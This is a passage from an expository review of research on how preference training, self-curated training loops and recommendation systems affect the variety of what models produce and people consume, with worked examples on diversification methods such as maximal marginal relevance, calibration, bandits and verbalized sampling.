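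Two of their results are more encouraging. In three of the four model families, newer models generally made more varied claims than older ones, with especially large gains for GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. Giving models web pages to draw on also added about 660 effective claims to a starting average of about 940. This gain was larger for topics about the United States than for most other countries, probably because the researchers searched from there. For five of the eight countries they checked against Wikipedia, the models' claims matched the English pages more than the local-language pages.

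### Is preference learning to blame?

All of these studies used finished chatbots, so they can't separate the effect of preference learning from everything else that shaped the models. An older experiment comes closer to doing this. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 writers to produce 300 argumentative essays. The writers worked either without a model, with suggestions from the base model GPT-3, or with suggestions from text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned with human feedback.

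Each model supplied about a third of the text. The researchers summarised each essay's main points and measured how much they overlapped with those of other essays on the same topic. The average overlap was 0.154 for people working alone, 0.158 with the base model and 0.166 with the tuned model. Only the increase with the tuned model was statistically significant. The passages people wrote themselves did not become more alike, so the increase came from the model's suggestions.

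This is good evidence that tuning matters and that a shared assistant does not always make essays more alike. It doesn't show which kind of tuning was responsible, because text-davinci-003 had also learned from example answers. In the Olmo 3 models, imitating examples removed more variety than preference training did. To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers would have to give writers copies of the same model saved just before and just after that stage.

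### Training the next model on the winners

Preferences can also narrow later models through training data. People share the outputs they like, and developers use reward models to pick good outputs for training. If the next model imitates those selected outputs, people and reward models then select from its outputs, and the cycle repeats.

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, describe this loop mathematically. In each round, a Bradley–Terry rule chooses winners from a large pool of the model's outputs, and the next model copies the winners exactly. With a single reward,

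new probability = old probability × e^score / (average of e^score)

Each round multiplies each answer's weight by e^score again, so after t rounds the total factor is e^(t × score). Training once with a KL penalty of strength β = 1/t gives the same result. Fifty rounds of mild selection therefore have the same effect as training once with β = 0.02, which in the earlier example left nearly all the probability on the best answer.

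Falahati and colleagues show that the outcome can differ if two groups take turns choosing. When the first group makes a share q of the selections, the multiplier becomes

q × e^score₁ / (average of e^score₁) + (1 − q) × e^score₂ / (average of e^score₂)

Suppose one group likes plain prose and makes 60% of the selections, while the other likes ornate prose and makes 40%. The table shows the long-run result if both groups' preferences are equally strong.

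| Score gap between the two styles | How often each group picks its favourite from a pair | Plain prose in the long run | Ornate prose in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| 1 | 73% | 72% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 91% | 9% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 100% | 0% |

When tastes differ sharply, each style keeps a share roughly equal to that of its supporters. When they differ only a little, the larger group's favourite takes over completely, even though the smaller group still makes 40% of the selections. Using several rewards therefore does not guarantee variety.

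The researchers' experiments show both outcomes. They retrained an image generator for 25 rounds on pictures selected from its own output, using rewards that each favoured one of ten classes, such as aeroplanes. Based on the reported entropy, the model ended up producing the equivalent of 1.0 class under a single reward, 3.0 under two equally frequent rewards and 5.4 under five. With two rewards in a 70/30 split, it again produced only about one. The gain from adding rewards is partly a result of the design, since each new reward favoured a different class. In a more realistic experiment with three reward models for image quality and appeal, using all three also preserved quality and variety better than using any one alone.

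They also retrained a small language model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, for 30 rounds. When they selected for helpfulness half the time and safety the other half, about 60% of two-word sequences remained distinct, compared with 47% to 49% when they selected for only one. This measures variety in wording, not in meaning.

These loops are more extreme than ordinary development, because the models learned only from their own selected outputs. Developers can add new human writing to the training data, which earlier research had treated as the main protection against collapse. That protection weakens if people have already run their writing through a chatbot.

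## Do recommendation systems narrow what people consume?

Recommendation systems also learn from choices they have already influenced. If a music service never offers someone folk music, it can't learn from its logs that she would have enjoyed it, and it may keep offering her a narrow selection. The writer Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" for this in 2011. In field experiments, however, some systems have narrowed what people consume and others have widened it. The result depends partly on what people would have seen otherwise, and on whether we measure one person's range or the whole population's.

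### How a wrong guess can last

Suppose a service estimates that a new listener will play 30% of the jazz tracks it recommends and 25% of the folk tracks. The jazz estimate is right, but she would play 40% of the folk tracks. The service recommends only jazz because jazz has the higher estimate. After 1,000 recommendations and about 300 plays, it has strong evidence that the figure for jazz is 30%. It has no new evidence about folk, so that estimate stays at 25% and the service keeps recommending jazz.

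The opposite mistake would correct itself. If the service had overestimated how much she liked folk, it would have recommended folk, recorded few plays and switched to jazz. The loop therefore preserves underestimates, which the service can find only by sometimes recommending what looks like the worse option.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated this loop with communities of 100 artificial users. In each round, ten new items arrived and each user chose one item. The study compared four common designs with random recommendations and with an ideal system that knew everyone's true tastes. The four designs ranked items by popularity, by how well their labels matched a user's past choices, by what the user's friends had chosen, or by matrix factorisation, which infers hidden tastes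 from patterns in everyone's choices.

They paired each user with the person the system treated as most similar, then measured similarity by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. When the systems trained only once, the pairs became slightly more alike than under the ideal system, but the difference soon shrank. When the systems retrained every round on all the choices so far, all four designs made the pairs more alike than the ideal system did, and the gap kept growing. Users paired at random also became more alike, especially when the system ranked by popularity.

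The evidence that this made the systems less useful is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Users who got less value from their choices than they would have with the ideal system tended to be more similar to their partners. But a system that misreads someone's taste could cause both, so this correlation doesn't show that similarity caused the loss.

The results also depend on how the artificial users choose. Each user multiplies an item's apparent value by n^(−0.8), where n is its position in the list, and picks the item with the highest result. An item in tenth place must look 6.3 times as valuable as the top item to beat it. Users often pick a worse item because it is nearer the top, and the system then learns from that choice as if it reflected only their taste. Chaney and colleagues report that other versions of the position effect gave similar results. In a preliminary test, reweighting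 the data to account for the system's influence made the recommendations more useful and the users less alike.

The simulation also kept each user's tastes fixed and did not let anyone choose the same item twice, so users could not tire of a genre. The researchers acknowledge that a varied collection is probably worth more than a collection of similar items, and they expect the harm would be larger if the simulation accounted for that extra value.

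### One person's range and everyone's range

A system can introduce each person to something new and still make the population's consumption less varied. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with four people and four items, A to D.

| Pattern | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Items per person | Items in total | Chance that two random picks match |
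|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tastes | A | B | C | D | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| Shared tastes | A, B | A, B | A, B | A, B | 2 | 2 | 50% |

If a system moves people from the first pattern to the second, each person's range doubles while the population's halves. The last column shows the collision probability, which economists call the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) when they use it to measure market concentration.

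In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009), Daniel Fleder and Kartik Hosanagar used a mathematical model and simulations to predict the move towards shared tastes. They studied collaborative filters, which recommend what similar customers bought or liked. Such a system can't recommend a product that has hardly any sales or ratings, even if a customer would love it. Popular products therefore get more recommendations, which bring more sales and further recommendations. A customer may discover new products this way, but many other customers discover the same ones.

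*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) tested the prediction with 1,138,238 visitors to a large retailer's Canadian website over two weeks in August 2013. The retailer showed about a tenth of visitors a panel of products that "people who viewed this item also viewed". Another tenth saw a similar panel based on purchases, and the rest saw no panel.

The study measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every product sells equally and close to 1 if a few products take nearly all the sales. Both panels made views and purchases across all shoppers more concentrated, and the purchase-based panel had the larger effect. Individual shoppers did not narrow their range. Purchase patterns suggested that the panels led people to new kinds of product, but led similar people to the same ones.

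The result for individuals is less certain than the result for the population. Most buyers bought only one item during the two weeks, so their purchases provide little evidence of how varied their buying was.

Niche products also sold more with the panels, although their market share fell. For example, if a niche product's sales rise from 10 to 11 while a bestseller's rise from 100 to 120, the niche product's share of the two falls from 9.1% to 8.4%. A few more customers find the niche product, but a measure of concentration shows only a loss of diversity.

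### Music and podcasts on Spotify

Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, studied about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million users in July 2019. They represented each song as a point in a space where songs that often appear on the same playlists are close together. They measured a listener's range by how far her songs lay from their average position. By this measure, someone who alternates between a funk song and a Gregorian chant has a wider range than someone who alternates between two Beatles songs, even though the number of songs is the same for both.

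The researchers compared each user's self-directed listening, such as searches and their own playlists, with their listening to songs the service chose. The service's choices were narrower for the vast majority of users. Users whose listening had become more varied since July 2018 had also tended to move away from the service's choices.

These are only associations. People may ask the service for similar music when they want something in the background, and search on their own when they feel adventurous. The service's choices also included playlists by human editors. *Follow the guides* (2021), a study of music streaming, found that algorithmic and editorial recommendations can push variety in opposite directions, depending on the listener. It also found that French radio stations usually repeated songs more than listeners did, but often played more songs by less popular artists.

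Holtz and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast there. For two weeks in 2019, their home screens showed a row of ten podcasts to try. One group got podcasts that a neural network had picked using their music history and demographic details. The other got the most popular podcasts among people of the same age group, gender and country.

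| Outcome | Effect of personalised recommendations |
|---|---|
| Podcast streams per user | +28.9% |
| Variety of categories per person, among those who listened | −11.5% |
| Differences between listeners in the categories they chose | +6.0% |

Individuals listened to a narrower range, while the range across the whole population widened. Personalisation also persuaded more people to listen, and these new listeners may have had narrower interests from the start, which could explain the individual narrowing. The researchers therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened in either group, and found that their range narrowed too. When people who played nothing are counted as having zero variety, average variety rose by 21%, simply because more people listened to something.

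The experiment did not test the feedback loop, because the recommendations stayed the same throughout and the row disappeared once someone played or followed a podcast. After the experiment, the effects shrank quickly and in some cases vanished, which suggests that two weeks of personalisation hadn't changed people's tastes much.

Holtz and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from Lee and Hosanagar's because the two studies used different algorithms, settings and measures. The difference in comparison groups seems a better explanation for why the population results went in opposite directions. The retailer's comparison group saw no recommendations, while Spotify's saw a list of popular podcasts, and almost any personalised list would spread listening more widely than that. The measure probably isn't the main reason, because personalisation still made listening less concentrated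 when Holtz and colleagues counted individual podcasts instead of categories, with the Gini coefficient falling from 0.692 to 0.642.

Holtz and colleagues also describe an experiment by Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2019) on a news website, in which personalisation narrowed the range of what individual readers read. The effect extended to parts of the site that were not personalised.

### Newer systems at Netflix

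Recommendation algorithms have changed a lot since the retailer's 2013 test. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 8.56 million Netflix subscribers between February and April 2025. For 60 days, one group kept the recommendation system as it was at the start, while the other received every update Netflix released.

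The updates reduced the HHI by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Subscribers played 0.62% more in total and 1.2% more distinct titles. The average person's range, measured by the number of titles, therefore also grew slightly, though the extra titles may have been much like the others.

The gains went mostly to moderately popular titles, and the least-watched half of the catalogue gained very little. Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which a system recommends hits when it has too little data on a viewer's taste for anything else. A better algorithm can identify a good match from less data, so it can recommend a moderately popular drama to someone who would prefer it to a hit. It still has too little data on the most obscure titles.

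In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of choice to the viewing of two million American Netflix users. They then simulated what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommendation system with older methods.

| Replacement | Chance of watching anything on a given day | HHI | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
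| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

Matrix factorisation was a leading method about ten years earlier. The comparison fits the idea that older systems concentrated viewing and newer ones concentrate it less, but only by one of the two measures. The HHI squares each title's share, so it depends mostly on the biggest hits. The Gini coefficient, which reflects inequality across the whole catalogue, hardly changed. Lee and Hosanagar used the Gini coefficient, so the large changes in the middle column don't explain their result. The researchers also simulated only a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation, so a well-run older system might have done better.

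All the researchers in both studies worked for Netflix or had been paid by it. The studies show that better personalisation can reduce concentration. Neither compares Netflix with a service that makes no recommendations, so they don't show that its viewers watch a wider range than they would if they browsed unaided.

### Showing people what the system had left out

If the feedback loop occurs, some people would like things that a system has stopped offering them. An experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users accidentally tested something close to this. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a 2022 campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to bed. Between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., the platform ranked these videos higher for a randomly chosen group of users until each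 had received one.

The researchers analysed 100,000 users each from the treatment and control groups. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for several weeks afterwards. The extra promotion had ended by then, but the system had begun recommending more videos related to celebrities.

Luo and colleagues argue that the system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them such videos, so it received too little evidence to change its estimate. The campaign supplied that evidence, as a few folk recommendations would have for the listener who got only jazz.

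This is good field evidence that a small change in what people see can alter later recommendations, but it doesn't show that their feeds became more varied. A feed has limited space, so more celebrity videos may have meant fewer of other kinds, and someone who already watched mostly entertainment could have ended up with a narrower feed.

### Is narrow consumption what people want?

Some people may get narrow recommendations because their tastes are narrow. In Anderson and colleagues' data, the variety of people's listening was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between scores a year apart. The researchers also ran a randomised test on 540,000 users of Spotify's free service, comparing songs close to each listener's usual taste with songs that were popular overall. The closer songs raised the number of plays by 26% among people with narrow listening habits and by 10% among people with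 broad ones, so a system that learns from plays could learn to favour familiar styles for both groups.

However, the same study found that people chose a wider range of music when they picked it themselves. If taste alone explained why the service's choices were narrower, we might expect the two ranges to be closer. But people may use each kind of listening for a different purpose, and data on plays alone can't show whether that explains the difference.

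Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) that people's impulses can conflict with their considered preferences, and that a platform recording only behaviour can't easily tell which kept someone watching. In their model, users can get very little from long sessions, and engagement can rise steadily until users suddenly quit.

A simplified example shows how both can happen. Suppose a woman opens a video app to watch a friend's clip, which is worth 15 points to her. She loses 2 points for each further video she watches, because on reflection she would rather do something else. After each video, there is a fixed chance that she impulsively watches another; otherwise she stops. She knows her habits, so she opens the app only if she expects the whole session to be worthwhile.

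| Chance that impulse carries her on | Average videos per session | Value of the session to her | Does she open the app? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 13 | Yes |
| 80% | 5 | 7 | Yes |
| 88% | 8.3 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 90% | 10, if she opened it | −3 | No |

As small changes make the app harder to put down, her viewing rises from two videos to more than eight, while the value she gets falls almost to zero. Judged by her viewing time, each change would look like an improvement. One more small change then makes her give up the app.

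Systems trained on engagement don't always make feeds too narrow. They learn to show whatever keeps a user watching, whether that is a run of similar clips or constant novelty, and the novelty may serve the user no better. Kleinberg and colleagues show that more engagement can make users happier or less happy, depending on how the content changes.

The same problem affects the evidence from Netflix and the short-video platform. Netflix's updates led subscribers to give 0.57% more positive ratings in total, which suggests they found more titles they liked. But the share of plays that earned a positive rating fell slightly. On the short-video platform, the only sign that users wanted more celebrity videos was that they watched more. Some may have found videos they valued, while others may have stayed up later than they wanted to.

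## Are people better served when recommendation systems aim for variety?

YouTube began drawing its recommendations from a wider set of topics after viewers told the company that watching one snickerdoodle recipe got them endless cookie videos. In tests on readers and viewers, a moderate push for variety often raised satisfaction or brought people back slightly more often, but a stronger push did worse. Some people seem to prefer repetition.

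### Penalising near-copies

Most corrections leave each item's score alone and change how the system builds a list from the scores, a step called re-ranking. One widely used method, maximal marginal relevance, dates from 1998. The system first picks the item with the highest score. It then fills each later place with the item that has the highest value of

(1 − λ) × score − λ × similarity to the closest item already picked

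where λ, a setting between 0 and 1, determines how much variety counts.

Suppose a film service has two heist films that each score 1 and a comedy that scores 0.7. On a scale from 0 to 1, the heist films' similarity to each other is 0.9, and the comedy's similarity to each of them is 0.1. The system picks one heist film first. With λ at 0.2, the other heist film gets 0.62 and the comedy gets 0.54, so the viewer sees both heist films. With λ at 0.4, the heist film gets 0.24 and the comedy gets 0.38, so the system picks the comedy second.

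A determinantal point process scores the whole set instead. It is a probability model that favours sets whose items are both good and different from one another. For two items with qualities q₁ and q₂ and a similarity of s, the set's score is

q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)

The two heist films together score 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.81), or 0.19. A heist film and the comedy score 1 × 0.49 × (1 − 0.01), or about 0.49, so the mixed pair ranks higher even though the comedy is a weaker film. Two exact copies score zero, however good they are. Moderate similarity lowers the score much less, and the second heist film would be a better choice than the comedy if its similarity to the first were below about 0.72. For larger sets, the score is the determinant of a matrix whose entries are quality × quality × similarity for every pair of items.

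Both methods need a good measure of similarity, which is hard to get. An early test with books used Amazon's categories. Some of these sort authors by the first letter of their surname, so two science-fiction writers could count as more alike because both surnames began with G.

### Book lists for 2,125 readers

Ziegler, McNee and colleagues (2005) ran that test in *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification*. They recruited 2,125 members of BookCrossing, a website for people who exchange books. Each member rated their interest in each of ten recommended books, then judged the list as a whole.

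The lists came from two kinds of collaborative filter. An item-based filter recommends books whose ratings from other members resemble those of books the member liked. A user-based filter recommends books liked by members with similar ratings. To add variety, the researchers ranked the candidate books by predicted interest and again by how little they resembled the books already picked, then took a weighted average of the two ranks. The second rank had a weight of 0, 30, 40, 50, 70 or 90%.

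Adding variety made the individual recommendations less accurate, and with both filters, members' average interest in each book tended to fall as the weight on variety rose. But with the item-based filter, satisfaction with the whole list rose, peaked at a weight of 40% and then declined. At 90%, members liked the list less than one with no added variety. At the peak, on average no more than three of the ten books differed from the original list. With the user-based filter, added variety had no measurable effect on satisfaction.

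The evidence is weaker than you would expect from the number of participants. Only about 177 people judged each of the 12 versions of the list, and the rise and fall in satisfaction was statistically significant only at a lenient threshold (p < 0.1). Members also judged the books together and before reading them, so they may have overvalued variety, as people often do when they choose several snacks at once.

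### Keeping a viewer's lesser interests

Penalising similarity makes a list more varied, but it doesn't aim for the mix of genres that a particular person likes. Steck (2018), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, considered a Netflix user who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. If the system knows only these totals, a romance has a 70% chance of matching the genre she plays next, and an action film 30%. The most accurate list of ten films is therefore all romances. If the system picked genres at random in her own proportions, it would match her next genre only 58% of the time.

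Taking popularity into account may still leave out action films for a viewer who is 2.33 times as likely to want a romance as an action film. Using a public data set of film ratings, Steck estimated that the top film in a genre is about 2.1 times as likely to be chosen as the tenth. Since 2.1 is less than 2.33, even the tenth romance would rank above the top action film for this viewer.

Steck proposed calibration, which means that the list should reflect a person's past interests in the right proportions. He measured the mismatch as

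Σ p(genre) × ln( p(genre) / q(genre) )

where p is the genre's share of her past viewing and q is its share of the list. (He mixed 1% of p into q, because a missing genre would otherwise make the mismatch infinite.) Ten romances give a mismatch of 1.13. Swapping one of them for an action film cuts this to 0.15, a second swap cuts it to 0.03, and a third removes it. The first action film makes by far the biggest difference. The system adds films one at a time, weighing their scores against the mismatch, with λ again setting the balance.

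Steck tested the method by withholding some films that users had rated highly and counting how many appeared in those users' top ten recommendations.

| Weight on calibration (λ) | Withheld films in the top ten | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.9% | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 20.9% | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 19.9% | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 17.0% | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 9.0% | 0.05 |

A weight of 0.5 removed 60% of the mismatch and lost only about one correct prediction in 20. But nobody saw these lists, so the test didn't measure whether viewers would have preferred them.

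A calibrated list can still lack variety. It could contain seven nearly identical romances, and it would never offer a documentary to someone who hasn't watched one. Steck therefore suggested adding a small share of every genre. He also pointed out that calibration could help people who share an account, because the tastes of whoever watches least can otherwise disappear from the recommendations.

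Calibration can also correct a system that recommends too many popular items. Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues (2023) tested this in a field study, *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation*, and reported that they could address this bias while maintaining users' interest and engagement.

### Why accuracy and variety seem to conflict

In both Ziegler's and Steck's tests, more variety eventually reduced accuracy. Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, argue that this conflict comes largely from how researchers define accuracy. The usual measures count every recommended film the viewer might like, even though she will watch only one tonight.

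Suppose there is a 70% chance that she wants a romance and a 30% chance that she wants an action film. A film of the wrong genre is worth nothing to her. Films of the right genre are worth 1 on average, but many are worth less and a few are worth much more (the model uses an exponential distribution). The service doesn't know which ones she would love.

| Ten recommended films | Expected worth of all ten together | Expected worth of the best one |
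|---|---|---|
| Ten romances | 7.0 | 2.05 |
| Seven romances, three action films | 5.8 | 2.37 |
| Five of each | 5.0 | 2.28 |

If she could watch all ten films, a list of only romances would be best. Since she watches only one, the best list has seven romances and three action films, the same proportions Steck wanted. A first action film adds 0.30 to the expected value of her best option, while a tenth romance adds only 0.07 because she already has nine to choose from.

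The best mix depends on how much films of the same genre vary in value. If their values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, a long list should be about 60% romance and 40% action. If a few masterpieces are worth far more than everything else, the list should contain more romances, because each extra one could be a masterpiece. Sometimes the less popular category should get more space. Peng and colleagues mention that supermarkets give more room to ice cream than to milk, although customers are less likely to buy it. In their model, this makes sense if a given tub of ice cream is less likely to satisfy someone who wants ice cream than a given carton of milk is to satisfy someone who wants milk.

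This is a good argument for variety because it works even for someone who has no taste for variety. But it assumes that she can recognise the best film on the list. If she usually picks whatever is near the top, as the artificial users in Chaney and colleagues' simulation did, the action films further down will help her less. The model also doesn't suit a playlist, where she hears every song. The best playlist in the model has only one genre if there is no limit on how much she consumes and no satiation. Peng and colleagues warn against taking this as a case for sameness, since people have other reasons to want variety.

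Variety doesn't always reduce accuracy, even by the usual measures. *Solving the apparent diversity-accuracy dilemma of recommender systems* (2008) combined an accurate method with one designed to find unusual items. On three data sets, a suitable blend of the two made recommendations both more accurate and more varied.

### Learning when someone needs a change

For a playlist, a system needs to know how quickly a listener tires of a song and how quickly she recovers. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, built a system to learn both. A "bandit" is a standard problem in which a program repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees how good the result was. The basic version assumes that each option's average reward never changes. In a rebounding bandit, the reward falls when the program repeats an option and recovers when it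 chooses something else:

enjoyment = b − λ × satiation

new satiation = γ × (old satiation + 1 if the song has just played)

Here b is how much she enjoys the song when it is fresh, λ is how strongly satiation affects her, and γ is the share of satiation that remains from one step to the next. This λ describes the listener and comes from data, unlike the λ in the re-ranking formulas.

Suppose she rates a song 10, 8, 7 and 6.5 on four plays in a row. A model with one fixed score would estimate about 7.9 and treat the differences from it as error. The new model uses the gap between each rating and the first one, which gives 0, 2, 3 and 3.5. Each gap after the first is half the previous one plus 2. The half is γ and the 2 is λ × γ, so λ is 4. The model fits all four ratings exactly, and the system can use λ as a measure of her wish for a change. If she never tired of the song, her ratings would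 stay level and λ would be zero.

The system can then plan a playlist. Suppose she would rate a second song 8 when it is fresh and would tire of it as quickly as her favourite. Six plays of her favourite would average 7.3, while alternating the two songs would average 8.3. Liu and colleagues proved that when all the songs are equally good and equally tiring, playing them in rotation is best. When the songs differ, resting a favourite can be better even when it is still the best choice at that moment, so the system has to plan several songs ahead.

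To learn these numbers, the program starts by playing each song many times in a row, which a listener who tires quickly would hate. In the model, satiation with one song also has no effect on similar songs, a weakness that McAlister avoided by tracking attributes such as sweetness. Because λ can't be negative, the model can't represent a song that people like more as they hear it more. Liu and colleagues tested the method only in simulations.

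A later experiment with people suggests that some do prefer repetition. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had 78 online workers read the same 50 comics, ten from each of five series, and rate each comic from 1 to 9. Forty of them rotated through the series, and the other 38 read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. But average ratings for all five series were higher with rotation, by 0.05 to 0.57 points, and three of the differences were statistically significant.

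The averages hid opposite preferences among daily and less frequent readers. People who didn't read comics every day rated each series 0.6 to 1.5 points higher when the series were rotated, while daily readers rated each series 0.4 to 0.7 points higher when they read it in one block. The less frequent readers may still have been exploring, or daily readers may tire of comics more slowly.

These groups were small, with only 33 daily readers in total. The paper's confidence intervals are also probably too narrow, because they treat each rating as independent even though every person gave ten ratings per series. But if the pattern is real, a service that gave everyone the average amount of variety would suit neither group well.

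### Live tests on video services

Video platforms have tested added variety on far more people. *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes* (Wilhelm, Ramanathan and Gillenwater, 2018) reports that diversifying YouTube's homepage with a model fitted to examples of users' preferences substantially increased engagement in both the short and long term.

*Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (Wang, Soldo and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer test on YouTube. The system estimates whether a viewer currently wants a channel she has never watched or a familiar one. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that she wants a new channel, and the first video it places is from a new channel and would please half of the people who want one. If she passes it over, the chance that she wants a new channel drops to 43%. The system chooses the second video as if she had passed over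 the first, which makes a familiar channel more likely, and continues in the same way down the page.

The new step raised the number of daily users by 0.05% and a measure of "enjoyment" by 0.09%, and both changes were statistically significant. On a service with a billion daily users, 0.05% would be 500,000 people. Users also watched a wider range of topics and returned more often to channels they had just discovered, which suggests they valued some of them. The effects on variety grew during the experiment. Earlier, in 2021, Minmin Chen and other Google researchers linked this kind of exploration to better long-term experience.

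Wang and colleagues then varied how strongly the system favoured variety. As they raised the setting from 0.005 to 0.04, users watched more topics and more new channels, while the predicted relevance of the recommendations fell. The number of daily users peaked at a setting of about 0.02. Ziegler and colleagues found the same rise and fall with books, but their study was much smaller and measured opinion instead of behaviour.

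The best time for variety also changed during the day. Viewers were more likely to try new channels after watching a lot in a session, perhaps because they had caught up with their favourites. A viewer's appetite for new channels varied considerably from hour to hour, but the daily average was fairly stable. A system that learned only the average would often offer novelty at the wrong time.

Other services have reported larger gains. *CAViaR* (2023) describes a model that estimates how much a lack of variety reduces people's engagement with each video. In a live test, the model raised engagement by 1.7% and daily users by 1.5%. YouTube's test may have found smaller effects because its comparison group already used a system that arranged the whole page.

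In *Full-stage Diversified Recommendation*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) compared several methods of increasing variety, in experiments with more than ten million users of a short-video platform. One method ranks each video relative to the average for its category. Suppose the system predicts that 20% of viewers will like a religious video, in a category that averages 10%, and that 40% will like a film clip, in a category that averages 38%. The religious video ranks higher, although fewer people are likely to enjoy it. This method and direct penalties for similarity did better than deliberately exploring new categories. Most measures improved, by up to 4.6%, but some of them measured variety itself, which the methods were designed to increase.

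Exploration may have done worse because its drawbacks are immediate. Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018) point out in *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage* that a system explores by showing people items whose appeal is uncertain, many of which will be disappointing. Any benefit comes later, so a short test can make exploration look worse than it is.

Recommending songs outside a listener's usual style can lower use, as it did in Anderson and colleagues' test on Spotify. The test compared familiar styles with hits, so it doesn't show that a varied playlist of well-chosen songs would fail, but it suggests that unfamiliar songs need to suit the listener in other ways.

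Nearly all the live tests measured how much people used a service, which is a poor guide to whether they were better off. Even the YouTube measure of enjoyment combined survey answers with time spent watching. Some services have goals other than increasing use. Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues (2025), in *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes*, developed their method for pass Culture, a French public scheme that helps young people pay for books, concerts and other cultural activities. The scheme is meant to broaden the range of things they do, so a teenager's first trip to the theatre could count as a success even if she opened the app no more often than before, though someone would have to ask her afterwards to find out whether she was glad she went.

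## Which remedies restore useful variety in generative models?

A recommendation system can make a list more varied by picking different items from its catalogue, but a chatbot has to write the items first, and after post-training it may keep writing nearly identical ones. The remedies range from rewording the request, which any user can do, to training a new model from scratch.

### Asking for several answers at once

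Zhang and colleagues, who proposed that raters have a typicality bias, also developed a remedy called verbalized sampling. They prompt the model to sample five responses at random from the full range of possible answers and give each a numeric probability. In a variant, they ask only for responses with a probability below 0.10.

Verbalized sampling relies on the idea that a trained model has a most likely reply to each kind of request. If someone asks for a joke about coffee, that reply is one particular joke, but if they ask for five jokes with their probabilities, it is a set of jokes. Zhang and colleagues argue that this set should resemble the range that the base model learned. In one of their examples, a model had to continue the words "Without a goodbye". Asked for one story at a time, it wrote three about a woman called Elara who had vanished and left her side of the bed cold. With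 verbalized sampling, it wrote about a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables.

Verbalized sampling increased the average embedding distance between answers to 1.6 to 2.1 times that of ordinary requests across poems, stories and jokes. It also recovered much of the variety that training had suppressed. Poems by the base version of one open model scored 45% for variety, out of a maximum of 100%. After DPO, the model scored 11% with ordinary requests and about 30% with verbalized sampling.

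Zhang and colleagues also asked people how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Type of text | One answer at a time | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The paper's headline gain of 25.7% in human ratings is about the size of the gain for poems. These ratings measured how different people found the poems from one another, not how much they liked them. For jokes, a plain list achieved nearly all of the improvement, but for stories it achieved almost none.

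Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found even less benefit from asking for probabilities. Their measure adds up the quality scores of all the distinct answers and divides by the highest total possible. With 50 answers to each open-ended request, GPT-4o scored 11.0% when asked to list all the answers it could, 8.7% when also asked for probabilities, and 7.3% with Zhang and colleagues' original prompt. A small Llama model scored 10.0%, 9.2% and 9.1% with the same three prompts. The plain list did at least as well on these requests, so most of the benefit of these prompts probably comes from generating each answer with the earlier ones in context.

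For a model picked at random, asking for a list of answers instead of one answer at a time doubled the number of distinct answers among 50, from 14 to 28. But average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10, and answers later in the list tended to be worse. On a second set of requests, the answers also shrank to about a third of their length. The shortening matters little for cat names or one-line jokes, but it could explain why a plain list improved Zhang and colleagues' stories so little.

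Users can also try another model. Liu and colleagues tested 18 models and found that the best one varied by request. The best single model overall scored 23.8%, and a program trained to pick a model for each request scored 26.3%. Picking the best model every time would have scored 33.0%.

### Why turning up the randomness fails

When Janus raised the temperature on text-davinci-002, which seems simpler than changing the prompt, the model produced nonsense before it produced useful variety. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in 14 language models in *Sampling More, Getting Less* and identified two faults in their next-token probabilities.

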